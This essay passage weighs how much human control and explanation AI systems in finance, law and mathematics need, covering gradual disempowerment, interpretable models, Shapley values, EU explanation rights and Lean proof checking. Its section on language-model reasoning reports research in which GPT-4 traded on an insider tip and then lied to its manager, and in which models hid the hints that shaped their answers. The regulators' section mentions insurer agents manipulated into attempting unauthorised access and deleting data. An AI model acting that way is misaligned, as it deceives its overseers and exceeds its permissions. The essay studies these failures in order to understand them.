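*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the best-known case against this kind of pessimism. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their owners had to reorganise them around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. Large financial firms' reluctance to let AI trade by itself fits this prediction. Their rapid adoption of AI for coding fits it less well, as does the fact that private investors can already hand an account to an agent. Slow adoption also only delays the later steps, though Christiano's caveat suggests that a long delay would be very valuable.

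Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that control depends on people reading every output. Firms can limit what a system can access, monitor and audit it, and install circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. These controls work well for trading, where a limit on position size caps the loss even if nobody understands the trade. They work less well for contracts, because a spending limit doesn't help anyone notice a missing clause. Random checks would help, but only while the firm has people who can do them well.

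Firms may have a business reason not to cut review too far. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and point out that self-driving car companies with better safety records have outlasted those with worse ones. This argument holds when a company soon suffers for its own errors. They accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety when the harm falls on other people, as happened with American steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Regulation ended this in those industries by making companies bear the cost of the harm. In the contract example, a law that made the firm pay at least £20,000 of each £50,000 loss would make review worthwhile.

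This history is the best reason to think that people can stop the process halfway. However, regulators could count burst boilers and dead miners, whereas a defective clause may not surface for years, and by then it may be hard to show who should pay. Kulveit and colleagues recommend mandatory human oversight of critical decisions but consider such rules mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that imposes it alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. For contracts and trading in one country, though, a stopgap that lasts for decades might be enough.

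Some precedents also count against the claim about skills. For example, people stopped doing long division by hand without losing control of anything important. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a person using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, while AI can increasingly decide that as well. Experiments are needed to show whether people who work with AI get worse at finding its errors. The answer matters because, if people keep their skills, a firm could reverse most of the other steps whenever it chose.

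Some firms can still go back to their old systems today. The bank that the Financial Stability Board described could postpone its new trading model because it still had the old one. A firm can keep this option open by keeping old systems running and staff in practice, but it has to pay for both every year, and the expense looks like waste until something goes wrong. Christiano's scenario of 100 billion AI employees is different because it assumes AI systems strong enough to resist. Nothing in the contract example leads to AI systems that strong.

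Another objection is that AI which faithfully serves its owners should prevent the harm. If shareholders don't want to live in Critch's production web, their companies' AI systems can tell them what is happening and carry out an order to stop. But in the contract example, even a perfectly faithful adviser would tell the firm to drop review, because that saves it money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can likewise drift away from what people want even if each system does what its owner asks. Faithful AI could still help people negotiate a rule binding all firms, and Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates and better bargaining tools among the possible remedies.

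The whole chain of six steps is also less likely than any single step. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including that of Kulveit and colleagues, notes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, or governments halted it, AI might never replace people widely enough to leave them powerless. The case for permanent disempowerment is therefore much more speculative than the modest version of the argument, in which firms cut review that everyone collectively would want them to keep. That version requires no further progress, only AI that is cheap and mostly right, and losses that fall on other people.

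### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

Some people who build AI expect to hand over far more than contract review. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this belief because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it good. He urged his lecture audience to reject the consensus, and published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on 18 November. A week earlier, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) had quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI but could see no alternative once superintelligence exists. Believing that AI will take control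 can help make it happen, because a firm that is sure its rivals will cut human review has less reason to keep its own.

The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases, but he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman also argued for keeping people in charge of the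 future, though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Castro reported in Newsweek (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or writing software. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they praised human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

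All these executives run companies that compete to sell AI that does more work with less supervision, so their statements are weak evidence of how much control people will keep. Amodei's distinction is real, and a person can consistently let AI draft a contract but refuse to let it write the law. But people who fear a gradual loss of control are worried about the tasks themselves. If AI carries out trades, contracts and audits from beginning to end, an elected government may still make the rules but be unable to tell whether anyone follows them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

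Amodei does want limits on some tasks, such as using AI to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, had written over 90% of the company's codebase by September and was already speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

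## The view that important decisions need explainable systems

Some people think important decisions should not depend on AI systems that nobody understands. They think that if a system's decisions can deprive someone of a loan, a job or their liberty, people should be able to follow how it reaches them. Some would accept an explanation that a separate method produces afterwards, while others would accept only a model that people can read for themselves.

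### Models simple enough to read

The best-known argument for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to building a model too complicated to follow and then attaching an explanation to it. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and it must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, a firm could use it instead. If it matches for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

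Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret tool that some US courts consult about reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS, given records from Broward County in Florida, produced this model instead:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
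3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two models wrongly predict arrests at similar rates and miss arrests at similar rates. A judge can see that the short model ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it as well, but many judges may not know this. Anyone can also see that the short model counts being a young man against a defendant, and can argue about whether that is fair.

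Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Although the four lines look like something a probation officer might have written, the algorithm chose them by searching for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

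share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate on structured data, which come in columns with clear meanings, such as income, age and missed payments. She once helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. But reading the models helped the team to find faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions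 significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple.

This is good evidence that firms should try a readable model before they assume it will do worse. It is weaker evidence that a readable model will always do as well, since the examples come largely from problems Rudin chose to work on. Even a gap of one percentage point can matter, because it means 1,000 more wrong decisions on 100,000 loan applications.

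In trading, the gap may be larger. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared methods of forecasting returns on US shares. Neural networks and models built from decision trees did best, in some cases doubling the performance of leading regression-based strategies, because they picked up combinations of signals that the simpler methods missed. These results come from past prices, and the simpler methods were not the carefully built readable models that Rudin recommends. Still, a fund manager who expects to lose half the profit by switching to a readable model will be hard to persuade.

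Traders have another reason to dislike readable models, since rivals might read them too. If rivals know that a fund will buy a share whenever its price falls 5%, they can buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price. Rudin argues that good design stops people from gaming credit scores, because whatever raises a good score should also make the borrower more creditworthy, but good design wouldn't protect the fund's rule. A readable model doesn't have to be public, though. The fund can read it and show it to its regulator in confidence.

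Rudin thinks black boxes are popular partly because they are profitable. Few people would pay to license a list of three rules. A company that sells a complicated model also suffers little when a prediction is wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial Rudin co-wrote, describes how Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a private company's machine-learning model during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities in places where people were finding ash on their cars.

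The argument applies to much of the AI that financial firms use. The most common type in the Bank of England's 2024 survey was gradient boosting, which firms often apply to the kind of structured data Rudin has in mind. The argument does not apply so easily to language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can draft a supply agreement. But a bank could have a language model write a twenty-line trading rule, ask a programmer to read it, and then run the rule without the model.

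### What a lender has to explain

EU law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A company had refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit was very good.

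A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value that the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. So that she could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU took a different approach. It held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand them. The person is entitled to the following:

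- an explanation, in a concise and understandable form, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result
- enough detail to understand which of her personal data went into the decision
- no exemption on the ground that the system is too complicated to explain
- a decision by a regulator or court, case by case, on how much she may see if the firm claims a trade secret. The firm has to show the regulator or court the information, and national law cannot simply let trade secrets win.

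The CJEU suggested that for a credit score it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that CK would have passed if she had lived at the same address two years longer. An agency can work this out even for a neural network by changing one entry and running the model again, provided it has kept the version that made the decision. The statement can be exactly true of the model even if nobody understands how it calculates the score.

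Rudin had complained that European law did not make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate. The words "actually applied" largely settle that. But she also doubts that this kind of what-if explanation is enough for important decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a refusal differs from person to person, and being told to owe $1,000 less does not help someone whose real difficulty is missing from the model's data. Usually many different changes would reverse the refusal, so a lender can truthfully mention the applicant's debts and leave out that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

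The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A lender can't always avoid it by buying a score from another firm. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it. But the right concerns personal data, so it doesn't entitle a pension fund to an explanation when it loses money on an AI system's trades, or a company when it signs an AI-drafted contract with another company.

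### How Shapley values divide up a score

A lender whose model is too complex to read usually relies on post-hoc methods, and one of the most widely used is based on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In a credit model, the method divides the score among the inputs in the same way.

Suppose that an applicant's score starts at 50, the average for all applicants. Her income alone would lift it to 60 and her repayment history alone would lift it to 70, but both together lift it to 90. How much credit income deserves depends on which input the method adds first:

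| Order | Income adds | Repayment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 30 |
| Repayment history first | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 15 points for income and 25 for repayment history. They add up to the 40 points that separate her score from the starting point. With n inputs, the same idea gives

credit for an input = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of (score just after adding it − score just before)

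Ten inputs can come in 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually use shortcuts or sample some of the orders.

The method is fair in a precise sense, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the lender approves scores of 72 or more, and an applicant hears that her income contributed 15 of her 90 points. Without that income, the model would have given her 70 and refused her, but she might think that she would have scored 75 and got the loan. The gap arises because income and repayment history together are worth 10 points more than the two separately, and the method splits those 10 points equally between them. Shapley values therefore do not give the applicant the what-if information that the CJEU suggested.

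Correlated inputs cause a worse problem. The model cannot run with an input missing, so to find the score for "income alone" the program has to fill in a repayment history. It can take histories from other applicants at random and average the resulting scores. But if the inputs are age and length of credit history, this method produces 22-year-olds with thirty years of borrowing. The model's training data included no such people, so its scores for them may be nonsense, and the explanation is calculated from those scores.

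The program can avoid impossible people by filling in only values that fit the applicant's known details, but it may then give credit to an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only income and gives 80 to high earners and 20 to low earners, with equal numbers of each. Suppose also that all the high earners live north of the river and all the low earners south of it. For a high earner, knowing the income moves the expected score from 50 to 80, and so does knowing the address, because it reveals the income. Whichever input comes first gets all 30 points, so over the two possible orders, income and address average 15 points each.

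Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made a similar mistake in their famous accusation against COMPAS. They built a simple model that imitated its scores. Their model depended on race even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with both, and COMPAS does not seem to combine its inputs in the simple way that their model assumed. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through those correlations. The example shows that an imitation can predict a model's output well while relying on different inputs, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair.

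Some explanation programs test a model on artificial records, which can describe people who could not exist. A dishonest firm could exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, named after two popular explanation programs, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race on realistic records but not on the artificial ones. The explanations often failed to show that race was the deciding factor. A regulator who relies on such explanations therefore also needs to test the model on real cases.

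### The reasons that language models give

Shapley values suit a model that turns a few dozen columns of data into one number. A language model may take in thousands of words and produce a ten-page contract, so people usually ask it to explain its output instead. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

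An AI system's explanation of how it reached an answer sometimes clearly does not match the calculation it performed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal calculations of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

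Another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), measured how often this happens when something improper influences the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or a note that appeared to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Further training on hard problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

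In a bank, the hint might be a manager's comment that an applicant is a friend. A model could base its loan decision on that comment and then write a page of plausible reasons about income and debts. An auditor who read only the reasons would find nothing wrong. A better check would be to delete the comment and run the application again, as the researchers did with their hints.

Other experiments suggest that the problem varies widely between models and tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no hints. They asked models whether one film came out before another, then asked the same question with the films swapped, along with other pairs of this kind. Some models answered yes to both questions and argued for each answer. By the researchers' measure, this happened on 13% of the pairs with OpenAI's small GPT-4o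 mini, but on only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, even though the same Claude model usually left out a planted hint.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also repeated the experiment with hints in 2025, but made some of the hints hard to use. Models had to work through several steps to benefit from these hints, and when they did, they nearly always wrote the steps down. This is encouraging for people who want to monitor AI agents, since a complicated fraud should take more working out than copying an answer. But this may not last, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

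A model may also give the person it works for an explanation that its own notes contradict. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an invented investment firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was in trouble and needed better results, and a trader then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model knew that management did not approve of insider trading, but it bought the shares anyway in about three-quarters of the runs. In most of those runs, it then told the manager that it had acted on market trends or similar public information, and it usually kept to that explanation when the manager asked whether it had known about the merger.

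Nobody had told the model to lie. The researchers had designed the situation to put it under pressure, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result doesn't measure how often a trading agent would do this today. But it shows why a firm should not treat an agent's report as a record of its reasons. The model's private notes were better evidence, because it often wrote there that it should hide the tip. Even without the notes, a log would have shown the tip arriving just before the purchase.

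### The regulators' compromise

Financial regulators have not banned AI systems that nobody can explain. The Financial Stability Board asks firms to adopt more explainable AI "if appropriate and feasible", or to consider compensating controls, which are safeguards for a system that people cannot explain well. This is the eighth of its twelve sound practices, the final version of which came out on 15 October 2026. All twelve are voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

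Under the June draft, a firm may choose a more explainable model if it does not perform significantly worse. If the firm uses a complex model, it can apply post-hoc explanation methods, but should not rely on a single method or on explanations alone. It should make up for what it still can't explain with safeguards such as tighter limits on the system's use, more testing, closer human review, or comparison with a rival model. If these safeguards don't bring the risk within the firm's own limits, the Board expects the firm to consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if that system performs worse.

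How much explanation a firm needs depends on the decision. The Board accepts that a firm might use a less explainable model to detect fraud if it catches more fraud, but suggests that lending and insurance decisions may need more explanation because they can harm customers. In one example, a lender wants to use a model with hundreds of inputs. Compliance staff find some inputs that are harmless in themselves but correlated with characteristics the lender is not allowed to use, and the lender removes them. It also sets higher standards for performance, monitors the model closely and keeps the old model running alongside it. In another example, an insurer has a language model show its reasoning on claims but knows that the reasoning may not match what the model did, so a qualified person checks every output before anyone uses it.

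The Board recommends logging an AI agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result. The insider-trading simulation suggests that logs of what an agent read and did are more useful than the agent's own explanation of its actions.

The Board also describes Project Noor, which aims to let supervisors examine banks' models directly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is running it with the authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia. They are building a prototype that explains a model's logic in plain language and pictures, so that a supervisor can see which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes. Supervisors would no longer have to rely on the bank's own explanation, but the prototype would still have the weaknesses of post-hoc methods, and presenting a misleading explanation clearly may make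 it more persuasive. Experiments can test whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes.

In *Managing explanations*, a BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) are willing to let banks use models that are harder to explain but perform better, if the banks manage the risks well, according to the summary on nocash.ro, a Romanian financial news site. They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Regulators could limit complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set an output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the bank's required capital. The floor therefore limits the damage from undetected errors without requiring anyone to explain the model. With a floor of 70%, for example, a bank that would need £100 million under the regulator's standard formula would have to hold at least £70 million, even if its own model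 calculated only £40 million.

An obvious objection is that this allows opaque systems. A firm decides what is "appropriate and feasible", and one that wants a black box can always cite some extra tests and a human reviewer to justify it. Firms would like to keep that freedom. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) urged the Board not to let its practices and case studies turn into detailed rules. A firm can also stay within its own risk limits and still do a good deal of harm if a wrongly refused borrower bears most of the loss.

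The reply is that a strict rule also does harm. According to cdbf.ch, a Swiss site on banking law, existing rules for banks' models would effectively prohibit the most advanced AI if regulators applied them strictly, and banks would lose tools that might manage risk better. The Board also argues that explainability is "not an end in itself" but a means to goals such as holding firms accountable and checking that a model makes sense. Sometimes other means work as well or better. In a DIGIT case study, a life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An explanation of the agents' ordinary decisions would probably not have revealed these problems.

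This is a good reply for fraud detection, where a bank can quickly release a payment that it blocked by mistake. It is less convincing for lending, where a readable model that the firm has not tried may do just as well. Rudin proposes a rule for such cases that would ban black boxes for certain important decisions if a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would only require a firm that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

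The milder rule would fit easily into the regulators' compromise. If a lender's black box predicts correctly for 91% of borrowers and the best readable model for 90.5%, the lender would have to explain to its regulator why the extra half a percentage point justifies using a model that nobody can follow. A firm could still cheat by putting little effort into the readable model, so the regulator would need staff able to build a better one. No readable model can draft contracts as a language model does, though, so there would be no comparison to report, and the case for using the language model has to rest on the quality of its drafts.

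## The view that tested performance is enough

Some people would judge every AI system by the quality of its output, even where there is another system that is easier to understand. They want to know how often a system is right and on what kinds of cases, and they would use it if it does better than the people or programs it would replace. If no one can explain how it works, they would test it more rather than reject it.

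### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested performance is enough in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Both drugs helped patients, and London thinks that was reason enough to use them.

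Plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes more tissue than other breast cancer operations, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the others.

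London concludes that when people know little about causes, careful testing is better evidence than a convincing theory. If doctors use an inaccurate model because they can understand it, patients may die whom an accurate black box would have saved, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

The argument is weaker in fields where people understand causes well. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, and London accepts that their explanations are good evidence. Financial markets look more like medicine, since nobody has a theory that reliably predicts tomorrow's prices. But medical researchers can give a drug to a random half of a large group of patients and compare the two halves, and next year's patients will probably respond much as this year's did. A profitable trading strategy can stop working because rivals notice the pattern and trade on it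 until the profit disappears. Past results are therefore better evidence for a drug than for a trading strategy.

London would limit a well-tested system to the uses it was tested for. In a well-known example, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. Critics cite this as proof that doctors need to be able to see how a model makes its predictions, since a doctor who trusted this one might send these patients home. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but had never been tested on predicting who would die without that care.

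London would therefore approve AI systems much as regulators approve drugs, for specific uses in which trials have shown they work. By this standard, a bank that has tested how well a model predicts missed payments at today's interest rates still has no evidence that the model can set those rates.

A later review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

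### Whether people are any easier to explain

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds, then sincerely cite her income as the reason for the decision. A judge who has already decided what outcome would be fair may search for a precedent to justify it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest, even though it may rest largely on an impression the judge could not fully explain.

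Human explanations are still useful. If Mary says she stayed at home because she is saving for a house, her friends understand her decision without knowing anything about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give people explanations of this practical kind, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They support a right to an explanation, but object to rules that require a view of the system's inner workings. They would also require regular independent reviews of the results of important decisions, whether made by a person or a machine.

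People may demand less from human decision-makers because they overestimate how well they understand them, according to a psychological study by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, summarised by Young (2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people's hidden motives lead to fairly predictable mistakes. AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. A bank that has employed loan officers for a century knows that some of them favour well-dressed applicants and can check for it, but it has no such experience with next month's version of its credit model. Hill would not trust people with important decisions either if they varied as much as AI systems do.

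This is a good reason to test AI systems more widely than people and to retest them after every update. It is a weaker reason to insist on explanations, because an explanation can hide an unfamiliar fault as easily as a familiar one.

Later evidence weakens another of Zerilli and colleagues' replies. Critics had pointed out that the threat of dismissal or prison encourages people to behave well, whereas nobody can punish an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answered that machines do not need such threats because nothing can tempt them to misbehave. Five years later, GPT-4 committed insider trading in a simulation after its manager pressured it to improve results.

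### Where results come quickly

Fraud detection suits this view well, and the Financial Stability Board accepts less explainable models there when they predict fraud better. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A readable model catches 700 of them and a neural network catches 800, and each blocks 2,000 honest payments. The neural network stops 100 more frauds a day without blocking more honest payments, so the bank would find it hard to justify the readable model to the extra victims. The bank can confirm the difference within weeks, because customers report payments they did not make and complain when their own payments fail.

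Judging by results can also lead a firm to reject AI, as it did for the bank that kept its old trading model. The new model did not consistently beat the old one on measures including stability, or how reliable a model's outputs remain over time. Parts of the new model's design also did not suit the conditions in which the bank planned to use it.

The Financial Stability Board advises firms, where possible, to decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year building a model may be tempted to lower the pass mark to whatever the model achieved.

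### What an error-free record proves

Suppose a firm tests an AI system on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. The system may still make errors, just too rarely for any to have turned up. If the chance of an error is p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

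(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. With 3,000 error-free tests, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

| Tests without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would cause in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
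| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the system's true error rate may be much lower. But to show that errors are ten times rarer, a firm needs ten times as many tests. A bank can run a fraud model on millions of past payments overnight, while testing a drafting system on 3,000 contracts costs £600,000 if a lawyer's review costs £200 per contract.

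The rule also assumes that someone notices every error. If reviewers catch only half of them, finding none in 3,000 contracts shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 500. If the firm relies on customer complaints instead, it may learn of almost no errors for years.

The limit no longer holds if conditions change. A bank could test the interest function with the leap-year fault on 3,000 loans from 2025, 2026 and 2027 and find no errors, because none of those years had a 29 February. On 29 February 2028, the function could miscalculate the interest on every new loan. The bank's statistics would be correct, but only for loans like the ones it had tested.

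A trading model can do well in tests and still fail in a market crash. Suppose it makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions when markets are calm and in 1 of every 10 during a crash. It has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests in calm markets without an error. In the first 1,000 decisions of a crash, it would make about 100 errors, and other firms' models might be failing at the same time.

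### When a small program can check everything

Mathematicians can sometimes check an AI system's output completely instead of checking a sample. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that each step follows from the rules, no matter who or what wrote it.

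Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A chess player can confirm a checkmate that a computer found, and a proof checker can check an argument with millions of steps.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge released no ordinary paper with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Volunteers verified it within about a day, without anyone having to read every line. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

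1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof, which any malicious code in the original files could not affect.

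Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that found the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they could follow why, and they are only beginning to understand the argument. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

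The view that results are enough is strongest when the result is a proof that checkers have verified, as with Claude's proof. It doesn't matter how Claude found it, how opaque Claude is, or whether Claude is usually right, because the checkers would have rejected a wrong step. People still have to trust the checkers and the statement of the theorem, which are both far smaller than the proof.

They do have to examine both carefully. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated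 the fault.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura offered some evidence for them. A researcher at OpenAI had used AI to look for more faults in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one it found.

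By October, Lean came with four extra checkers, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them has a mathematical proof that its method can't accept a contradiction, if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote this checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The software that turns the checker into a running program could still have a bug, so the developers also made a version in another language.

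Even a perfect proof checker would not protect against a badly stated theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's usual type for whole numbers includes zero, so a version of the theorem that does not exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a meaningful statement, though not as proven.

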